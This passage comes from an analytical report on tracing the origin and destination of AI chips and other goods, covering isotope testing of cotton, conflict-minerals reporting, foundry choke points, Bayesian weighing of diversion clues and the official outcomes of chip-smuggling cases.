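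Import bans and export controls also differ in legal effect. A company can comply with an import ban by supplying that country from a clean line that really is separate, even if its tainted goods go to other countries. Murphy and Ilchi complain that countries without such bans became dumping grounds, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Confronting the Solar Manufacturing Industry's Human Rights Problem* calls for a stricter standard than tracing individual shipments. Under export controls, sending 90 percent of its servers to permitted customers gives a company no defence for sending the other 10 percent to prohibited ones.

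### Laboratory tests on cotton

Some goods carry physical evidence of where they came from. Cotton plants take hydrogen and oxygen from local water, and the share of heavier atoms, or isotopes, in that water varies from place to place. The carbon in the plant also varies with growing conditions. A laboratory burns or heats a small sample, measures the ratio of heavy to light atoms (*R*) and compares it with an international standard:

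δ = (*R* of the sample ÷ *R* of the standard − 1) × 1,000

*Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry* (Eckmann and Beussman, 2026) measured carbon, oxygen and hydrogen isotope ratios in eight products, including undershirts, towels and gauze. Any two products differed in at least one of the three ratios, while three shirts from the same package were indistinguishable. About a millimetre of thread was enough for a test.

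The sewing thread in one shirt had an oxygen value of 11.3, while the cloth had a value of 30.3. That gap of 19 is wider than the range across all eight products, from 22 to 33.8. Thread often contains synthetic fibre, and its cotton may come from a different source. In another shirt, the back panel differed from the sleeves. A laboratory must therefore test each part separately, just as it must test both the processor die and the memory in an AI chip.

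Distinguishing the cotton in two shirts is easier than identifying where it grew, which requires reference samples of known origin. In one study of raw cotton, isotope analysis placed 15 of 17 American samples (88 percent) in a single group. Another study sorted 55 samples from 11 countries using a model based on hydrogen and carbon isotopes and 11 metals that plants absorb from the soil. The model matched samples to their reported country at least 2.5 times as often as chance, a minimum of only about 23 percent if chance means one in 11.

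It is often easier to rule out a place of origin than to identify one. Plants also absorb strontium, whose isotope ratios depend on the local rock. *Strontium isotope evidence for a trade network between southeastern Arabia and India* compares ancient cotton from Mleiha, in today's United Arab Emirates, with plants that grew in the area. The cotton had higher ratios than the local plants, which is evidence that traders brought it there. The ratios alone can't identify where it grew, because many places outside Arabia could match them.

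Blending can defeat the test, because a mixture has roughly the average value of its ingredients. Two of the undershirts that Eckmann and Beussman tested had oxygen values of 24.7 and 31.2, so an equal blend of their cotton would measure about 28.0, almost the same as one of the towels (28.1). The blend's hydrogen value would also match the towel's within measurement error. Only a difference of about half a unit in carbon would show that the blend was not the towel's cotton.

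Clothing often blends cotton from different places. Applied DNA Sciences and a partner tested 822 products between February 2023 and March 2024 and found Xinjiang cotton in 19 percent, according to The Business of Fashion. Of the products that tested positive, 57 percent were labelled as containing only American cotton, and two-thirds also contained cotton from outside Xinjiang. A likely reason, according to Fashion Dive, is that China was the largest buyer of American cotton in 2023. The labels may have been accurate about part of the fibre.

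The accuracy of the 19 percent figure depends on the test's error rate. If a test detected 90 percent of products with Xinjiang cotton and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, a positive rate of 19 percent would mean that about 16 percent of the products contained it. Roughly 34 of the 156 positives would be wrong. Those errors would hardly change the overall picture, but they would matter a great deal to an importer whose shipment was wrongly flagged.

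US customs has found Xinjiang cotton at a similar rate in much smaller samples. In one batch, 10 of 37 garments were consistent with cotton from the region (Safaya, 2023, *Isotopic testing shows ten of 37 garments contain Xinjiang cotton*). The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Reuters, gave the total for three batches as 13 of 86, or 15 percent. Even if officers had picked the 86 items at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 24 percent. Officers have not explained how they chose the items.

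The 86 tests cost $1.3 million, or about $15,000 each (Barnabi, *Testing reveals cotton sourced from forced labor in China available for purchase*). In 2023 a customs official told reporters that isotope testing was not yet a "routine process" (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Customs has since expanded three of its laboratories but still can't test all imports (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Importer due diligence should include isotopic testing, CBP says*). It wants importers to pay for their own tests. It advises them to use accredited laboratories with good reference libraries and not to rely on isotopes alone, according to *Isotopic Testing* by the customs broker GHY. The mid-2026 guidance includes an appendix on isotopes, which officers may use to check for blending as well as origin (Holland & Knight, 2026).

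Cotton's own DNA can identify its species or variety, but farmers in several countries may grow the same variety. A producer can instead spray cotton with a synthetic DNA marker at the gin, where machines separate the fibre from the seeds, and a laboratory can look for that marker in the finished shirt. This proves origin only for producers who choose to take part. The US Defense Logistics Agency once required suppliers to mark military microchips with plant DNA, so the technique works on chips. But a manufacturer that refuses audits has no reason to apply it, and the secret keys in recent Nvidia processors identify each chip more precisely.

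### Why silicon loses the mark of its mine

Refining removes most of what a laboratory would look for in silicon. Quartz is silicon dioxide, and a furnace strips away its oxygen with carbon:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Smelting quartz into silicon removes its oxygen, the element that holds most of the geographical information in cotton, as carbon monoxide. The chemical plant then turns the silicon into a liquid or gas, distils it repeatedly and deposits it as a solid. Chipmakers need silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion, so the metals that might have identified the mine are almost entirely gone. The polysilicon picks up new oxygen when the ingot maker melts it, but from the quartz crucible, so that oxygen isn't evidence of where the silicon was mined.

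Silicon's own isotope ratio could in principle survive distillation, which hardly separates the isotopes. But the ratio in quartz from different mines often differs by less than one part in a thousand, and the furnace and the deposition step can shift it by a similar amount. Blending then averages out the remaining differences. Crawford and Murphy traced silicon using documents and knowledge of the industry rather than laboratory tests.

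A similar limit applies to gold. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, mentions a "geoforensic passport" developed by the refiner Metalor and the University of Lausanne, which compares gold with the chemical profile of ore from known mines. The test relies on the gold's natural impurities, so it has to be done before final refining.

Even a perfect test for the mine would not show where a chip was fabricated. A few wafer makers supply foundries worldwide, so wafers made from the same quartz could go to both TSMC and SMIC. US customs long treated the place of assembly as a chip's origin, but its recent rulings use the place of fabrication, as does the 2025 Chinese notice. Fabrication leaves a mark that a laboratory can see in a cross-section of the die and that nobody can alter without destroying the chip.

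A foundry's mark is in some ways better than cotton's, because cotton can be blended but each die comes from one foundry. It is worse at identifying a place, because two plants using the same recipe make nearly identical chips, while two farms with the same owner still get different rain. The experiment on test circuits from two factories suggests that plants do differ slightly. But production lots from one factory differed about as much as the two factories did, so a reference library would need chips from many lots, much as a cotton library needs samples from different years.

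### Conflict minerals and the smelter

Electronics companies already run one large tracing system. A 2010 US law covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, whose trade helped fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Since 2014, companies listed in the United States that need these metals for their products have had to report each year to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. They must first ask whether the metals may have come from Congo or its neighbours and, if so, investigate further.

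Most of them send their suppliers the same questionnaire, a spreadsheet from the Responsible Minerals Initiative (2026), an industry body with more than 500 member companies. It asks which smelters and refiners processed the metal and which country the ore came from. Intel's *Conflict Minerals Reporting Template* adds that the answers help find smelters the initiative has not yet audited. Suppliers pass the answers up the chain, as they do with other declarations. A shared form saves a supplier from answering hundreds of different ones, and the chip industry could adopt one for foundries.

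The mineral supply chain is narrowest at the smelters, where a few hundred companies buy ore from thousands of mines, mix it in their furnaces and sell metal to thousands of manufacturers. A smelter is therefore the last company that can know which mine a batch came from. Independent assessors examine smelters' purchasing, and the initiative publishes a list of those that meet its standard. A manufacturer can then check the smelters its suppliers named against that list without visiting a mine.

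After a decade of reporting, most filers still could not say where their metals came from. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. About 94 percent of filers had gone beyond the initial inquiry, and of those, 62 percent could not determine the origin. Another 33 percent concluded that the metals may have come from Congo or its neighbours, and 5 percent gave no clear answer. None could show that their metals came from elsewhere. These estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

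According to GAO, 42 percent of the companies that surveyed suppliers reported that some did not reply, and some distributors said the survey did not apply to them because they did not manufacture anything. Other suppliers listed the smelters for all their products, including those the customer had not bought. Donaldson, an American maker of filters, received answers from 63 percent of its 1,081 suppliers for 2023. Its filing lists 352 smelters and refiners, of which 225 met the initiative's standard, 91 had not enrolled and 29 had failed to meet it. A list like this cannot show which smelter's tin is in a particular filter.

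The audits also have gaps. Some smelters have withdrawn, arguing that many of their direct customers do not have to file reports. Smelters also treat their sources as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes reveal only a risk category or one combined list of countries for all smelters. At the mines, workers tag bags of ore to record its origin, but smugglers have obtained genuine tags for ore from mines that armed groups control. The initiative belongs to the Responsible Business Alliance, one of the six organisations that China banned dealings with in August 2026, so Chinese smelters may now hesitate to admit its assessors.

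Companies have had little reason to do better, because the regulator's staff said in 2017 that they would not recommend action against companies that skip the deeper investigation. That relief still applied to the June 2026 filings, according to Mondaq's *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1, 2026*. The same month, two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, and a Rwandan official's complaint that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in Congo, although experts told it that companies now track their metals better.

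The complaint about an "Africa-free" market also applies to chips. If tracing costs more than switching suppliers, a server brand may drop every Chinese-made part instead of identifying the ones from SMIC. That could satisfy a purchasing ban, but it would hurt suppliers that had done nothing wrong and expose the brand to retaliation in China.

### Smelters compared with foundries and memory makers

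Far fewer companies make advanced chips than smelt and refine minerals. Donaldson's suppliers alone named 352 smelters and refiners, while TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC make nearly all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make nearly all HBM. A programme covering those foundries and memory makers would have fewer companies to monitor than a smelter programme has in a single country.

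Smelting also removes the physical evidence of which mine an ore came from, so only paperwork can then show whether the metal came from a good mine or a bad one. A chip's die, however, keeps the mark of the foundry that made it, so a laboratory can disprove a false declaration years later without the foundry's help.

Buyers have less influence over foundries than over smelters. A manufacturer can tell its suppliers to stop using one smelter out of hundreds, and some have done so, but few designers can threaten to leave TSMC. So pressure has to come from governments, as it did when BIS made foundries report on authorised designers every quarter. SMIC is the equivalent of a smelter that never enrolled, and Huawei's move into HBM shows that the number of companies outside the system can grow.

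The choke point is also less useful for enforcing export controls than for tracing minerals. People who trace minerals want to know what happened before the metal left the smelter, which the smelter's purchase records cover. Export control enforcers want to know what happened after the chip left the foundry, and TSMC's records led only as far as Sophgo. Monitoring a handful of foundries would therefore do much to establish who made a chip but much less to establish who has it now.

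The table applies the same test to each method.

| Method | Fact that makes it work | Do chips meet it? | Verdict for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk research | Companies publish their names, owners and suppliers | Partly; listed companies do, small resellers rarely | Useful for finding owners, weak on deliveries |
| Assuming the worst about unknown sources | The suspect region supplies a large share | No for mature chips, at about 2.8 percent | Would flag almost every server |
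| Comparing capacity on split lines | Outsiders can estimate each production step | Partly; serial numbers help where someone shares them | Useful with purchase records |
| Isotopes and trace elements | The material keeps a mark of the place through processing | No; refining and blending remove it | Use cross-sections of the die instead |
| DNA markers | A willing producer tags the goods at the source | Only if the manufacturer cooperates | Signing keys do the job better |
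| Shared questionnaire | Each supplier knows the answer and passes it on | Rarely beyond the chip's designer | Worth adopting, but weak without samples to check it |
| Audits at the choke point | A few companies handle nearly all the goods | Yes, more clearly than for metals | Strong on who made a chip, weak on where it went |

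## How strong the combined evidence is

An investigator who can't see a company's books usually has several clues of uneven quality, such as a gap in trade figures, a hidden owner or a serial number in a loan filing. If these all point to one company, someone has to decide whether together they justify a letter, a cancelled order or a criminal charge. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, shows how to combine the clues.

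### Multiplying the odds

The rule works with odds, which compare the chance that something happened with the chance that it did not. A 10 percent chance of diversion is odds of 1 to 9. Each clue then multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × the likelihood ratio of each clue

likelihood ratio = how often the clue appears when diversion happened ÷ how often it appears when it did not

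This example uses invented numbers. One in ten companies of a certain kind diverts servers. A trade gap appears in the records of 40 percent of the diverters and 10 percent of the honest companies, a ratio of 4. About 60 percent of the diverters and 30 percent of the honest companies have a hidden Chinese owner, a ratio of 2. Investigators find a serial number from the company's purchases in a Chinese filing for 40 percent of the diverters and 2 percent of the honest companies, a ratio of 20. An honest company's serial number might appear there because of swapped labels, misread records or machines that entered China lawfully.

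| Evidence | Ratio | Odds of diversion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Trade gap | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Ownership link | 2 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Serial match | 20 | 160 to 9 | 95% |

Multiplying the clues' likelihood ratios is correct only if errors in one clue are independent of errors in the others. For example, a clerk's single wrong consignee entry could produce both the trade gap and the ownership link if both come from the same shipment database. If the investigator therefore gives these two clues a combined likelihood ratio of 4, the probability is 31 percent before the serial match and 90 percent after it.

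A shared source also limits the combined strength of the clues taken from it. If there is a 2 percent chance that the source is wrong in a way that would produce all of them, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 50. All 22 Dell serial numbers in the Shanghai filing come from one anonymous person's reading of Dell's records, so 2,200 serial numbers from the same person would be hardly any stronger as evidence.

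The starting odds matter as much as the clues. With the same three clues, a company that starts at odds of 1 to 99 reaches a probability of 62 percent, while one that starts at 1 to 999 reaches only 14 percent. An investigator who picked the company because of its trade gap must leave the gap out of the multiplication, since the starting odds already reflect it.

Some facts that sound damaging have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025) reports that prosecutors in the Aperia case put the alleged fraud at $250 million and told the court that the chief executive had received an eight-figure dividend from a company implicated in the case. A lawful reseller with sales of that size might pay its owner a similar dividend.

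### When several reports are one clue

Many of the published figures on chip smuggling share data. For example, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025). CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 processors and card listings about 400, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Brokers can advertise goods that somebody else holds, so several listings may describe the same chips.

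Epoch AI could not tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 were also in the Super Micro indictment. If some were, the newspaper's reporting supports the prosecutors' claim that servers reached China, but adding the two quantities would count those chips twice. The quantities in the Megaspeed and Super Micro allegations can probably be added, because they seem to involve different buyers. Epoch AI concluded this from reporting on Megaspeed's suppliers, and Super Micro denies that Megaspeed was ever a customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*.

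Articles that repeat the same claim count as one source. Many outlets carried The Information's allegation that a network had moved 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, but Outlook India noted that Reuters could not verify it.

Customs totals are a more independent check because they do not depend on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain this gap well, because a Malaysian exporter of restricted servers has a reason to misdescribe them, while the Chinese importer has little to hide from Chinese customs, since selling the chips is legal in China.

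Lawful trade could explain some of the gap. China records imports by country of origin, so a server that a Malaysian factory built and sold through Hong Kong would appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling. The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 12,300 servers with 98,000 chips at the price of Shreya's servers, roughly $260,000 each. That is about a fifth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for the same two years, so the gap is compatible with the estimate but doesn't confirm the rest of it.

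### What a refusal proves

A refused audit, like any other clue, has a likelihood ratio. If 80 percent of guilty companies and 20 percent of innocent ones refuse, the ratio is 4, the same as for the trade gap. Where a law makes nearly everyone refuse, as China's rules may, the ratio approaches 1.

Accepting an audit is also evidence. If 20 percent of guilty companies and 80 percent of innocent ones accept, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers a 10 percent probability of guilt to under 3 percent. This assumes guilty companies have more to fear from an audit than innocent ones. But the Super Micro indictment alleges that the group staged replicas for inspectors, and a company that can do that will accept an audit as readily as an innocent one. Acceptance then has a ratio near 1, so it provides almost no evidence until an inspector opens a machine.

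A partial refusal can be more revealing than a complete one. If a Chinese supplier names the foundries behind its other boards but not the board in question, Chinese law is a less convincing explanation for its silence. The investigator can also ask for a substitute, such as the foundry's name without the price or confirmation from an independent lawyer. Honest companies should agree to this more often than guilty ones, so their responses restore some of the evidential value that a refusal loses under a general ban.

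### When nobody could have seen it

Finding no evidence of diversion is also a clue, but its strength depends on how likely investigators were to find evidence if diversion had happened. If they would have found it in 90 percent of cases, and never wrongly accuse an honest company, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers a 10 percent probability of diversion to about 1 percent. At Epoch AI's middle detection rate of about 25 percent, the ratio is 0.75 and the probability falls only to 7.7 percent, while if nobody looked, it stays at 10 percent.

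In mid-2025 Nvidia maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. By then Hsu's exports through Hao Global had already ended, and federal agents had intercepted some of the boards. The public learned of the case only in December 2025, from court documents that the Department of Justice described as newly unsealed. Nvidia may have honestly reported what it knew, but its statement was poor evidence of whether chips had been diverted.

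Delays in uncovering illegal exports are normal. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile network, investigators in recent US prosecutions reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. In one case from August 2025, the alleged exports had begun in October 2022. A clean record for last year's shipments is therefore weaker evidence than a clean record for shipments from three years ago.

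Borders also limit what officials can see. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said of the servers that had gone to Malaysia, "We have no visibility beyond our borders," according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The Straits Times reported that his ministry later said the police could not rely on companies' declarations alone and had received only limited help from the United States concerning Super Micro. The police's finding of insufficient evidence against Alice Huang is therefore weak evidence of where the servers went.

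### Scales for grading evidence

Several published standards help investigators state their confidence, though none is specific to hardware. Under the Admiralty Code, which NATO countries use, an analyst grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. The letters run from A, for a completely reliable source, to F, for a source whose reliability the analyst cannot judge. The numbers run from 1, for information that independent sources confirm, to 6, for information whose truth the analyst cannot judge. If a data company supplied a precise shipment record but would not say where it got it, the analyst would grade the source F.

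A US intelligence directive, ICD 203, assigns probabilities to words. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. On that scale, the invented company is "unlikely" to be a diverter after the trade gap, has a "roughly even chance" of being one after the ownership link, and is at the border of "almost certain" after the serial match. The Berkeley Protocol, from the University of California and the UN human rights office, covers how to collect, preserve and verify online material so that courts can use it, but it has no scale for grading the strength of evidence.

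Reports on chip smuggling mostly use their own terms to express confidence. C4ADS (2026) wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the diversion, but this assumes that nearly all the chips it counted involved real violations, and older models such as the A100 may not have. "Consistent with" is much weaker, since an innocent explanation can fit the same data. Shanmugam was unusually careful in March 2025, when he said the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and added, "I think that's the highest I can put it at," according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*.

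### How much proof each decision needs

Asking questions requires much less evidence than convicting someone of a crime. The table compares the evidence about the invented company with the usual legal tests. The law doesn't define these tests as percentages, so the last column is a judgement.

| Decision | Proof needed | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | A warning sign | Enough after the trade gap (31%) |
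| Stop a sale | A warning sign that the buyer has not explained | Enough after the ownership link (47%), if the buyer gives no answer |
| List the company | Reasonable cause to believe it is involved or poses a significant risk | Arguable at 47%, strong at 95% |
| Convict a person | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that this person broke the law wilfully | Not enough even at 95% |

An anonymous tip prompted Singapore's police to begin their inquiry. BIS guidance requires exporters to inquire when there is a red flag, and Avellar and Grunewald note that exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. A private seller can go further and refuse any customer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list 17 months before the Commerce Department listed the company.

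A company can be added to the Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The facts may concern a significant risk of future involvement, so a company can be listed without having diverted anything. The Commerce Department cited such a risk when it listed Megaspeed, and it will review licence applications under a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

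A conviction requires proof that the first buyer knew the machine would go to China. The serial match in the example is strong evidence that it got there, but hardly any evidence of what the buyer knew. To prove that, prosecutors need messages, payments or witnesses. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, over an alleged $300 million smuggling scheme. The charges remain unproven. The indictment cites a purchase order for 27 H100 servers, a packing list for their shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Customs data could have shown outsiders the shipment to Kuala Lumpur at most.

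Some cases reach sentencing. In June 2026, a federal court in California gave a Chinese national a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Accusing the wrong company

The more evidence an investigator requires before publishing a company's name, the fewer honest companies are wrongly named, but the more diverters are missed. Suppose 1,000 companies resemble the invented one, and 100 of them are diverters. An investigator who names every company with both a trade gap and an ownership link will name about 24 diverters and 27 honest companies. Waiting for a serial match cuts the list to about ten companies, usually with no honest ones among them, but leaves about 90 diverters unnamed. A regulator can reasonably use the longer list to decide where to send inspectors, but a newspaper cannot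 reasonably print it.

Large distributors are especially exposed to suspicion because their parts turn up in so many places. On 8 October 2025, BIS listed ten companies that it believed had helped buy American components found in the drones of Iranian-backed groups. Two were units of Arrow Electronics, one of the few major distributors of electronic components. Arrow said its units had complied with US rules and announced within two weeks that they would be removed from the list, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025).

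The official reversal, which took effect on 10 November, was narrower. BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trading and six aliases but kept the entry for Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), according to the Federal Register (2025). BIS cited new information about how the aliases were related to the Chinese unit, along with promises of stricter compliance. It did not say that anyone had traced the drone parts wrongly. The parts may well have passed through Arrow, as a large share of all such parts does. If so, the mistake was in how much BIS inferred from that.

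Removal from the list is not always an admission of error. BIS removed the Canadian software company Sandvine in 2024 after it improved its human rights controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The committee of government departments that decides on listings needs only a majority to add a company but a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed. Arrow got its Chinese unit removed in 33 days, but a small trading company without American lawyers could lose its suppliers long before anyone reviewed its file.

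### Traces and later official findings

The table compares what outsiders concluded in the main cases with what officials have done since, as of December 2026. A listing, charge or seizure shows that officials had enough evidence for that step, but only a plea or a verdict settles the facts of a crime.

| Case | What outside tracing concluded | Later official result | Still alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
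| Huawei and Sophgo | TSMC made the die in an Ascend 910B | BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025 | Whether Sophgo acted for Huawei, and how many dies it passed on |
| Shreya, India to Russia | 1,111 Dell servers went to Russian traders | The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya in October 2024 | How Shreya obtained the servers |
| Aperia and the Shanghai servers | 22 Dell servers sold to Aperia were in Shanghai by January 2025 | Fraud charges in Singapore, no verdict | False end-user statements, and who moved the servers |
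| Megaspeed | About 50,000 imported processors were not in Nvidia's count | Entity List in November 2026, no charges | Whether any processor reached China |
| Hao Global | Records tied the Hong Kong payer to a Shenzhen company, after the pleas | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company | The charges against Gong and Yuan |
| Super Micro | The Thai buyer lacked the power to run its order, after the indictment | Guilty plea by Sun | The charges against Liaw and Chang, and Alibaba's alleged role |
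| Malaysian airport servers | None | Two seizures, 102 servers in all | Who sent them, and their destination |

The two guilty pleas are weak evidence of how well outsiders can trace hardware, because investigators with access to private records worked on both cases first. The Huawei case is a better test, because TechInsights had only the silicon and the match with Sophgo's order came afterwards. The Shreya case began with public records, but officials may have used the same Indian customs data, in which case the sanctions do not independently confirm those data.

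Even a guilty plea can establish less than the headline figure suggests. The Justice Department put Hsu's exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Hsu paid Lenovo roughly $23,000 a processor, so those chips cost about $41 million, or about a quarter of the total. Agents may have stopped or seized much of the rest.

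Official results have not contradicted the physical findings in the table, but seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate. They are also not a random sample, because journalists publish their strongest traces and prosecutors bring the cases they expect to win. Nobody keeps a public count of the traces that researchers dropped.

The corrections about the maker of Huawei's 910B die, the solar company Maxeon and Arrow's Chinese unit each overturned the conclusion drawn from the original observation, but not the observation itself. Such mistakes are much easier for others to find when investigators publish the observation separately from the conclusion, with the serial numbers, images or records behind it.
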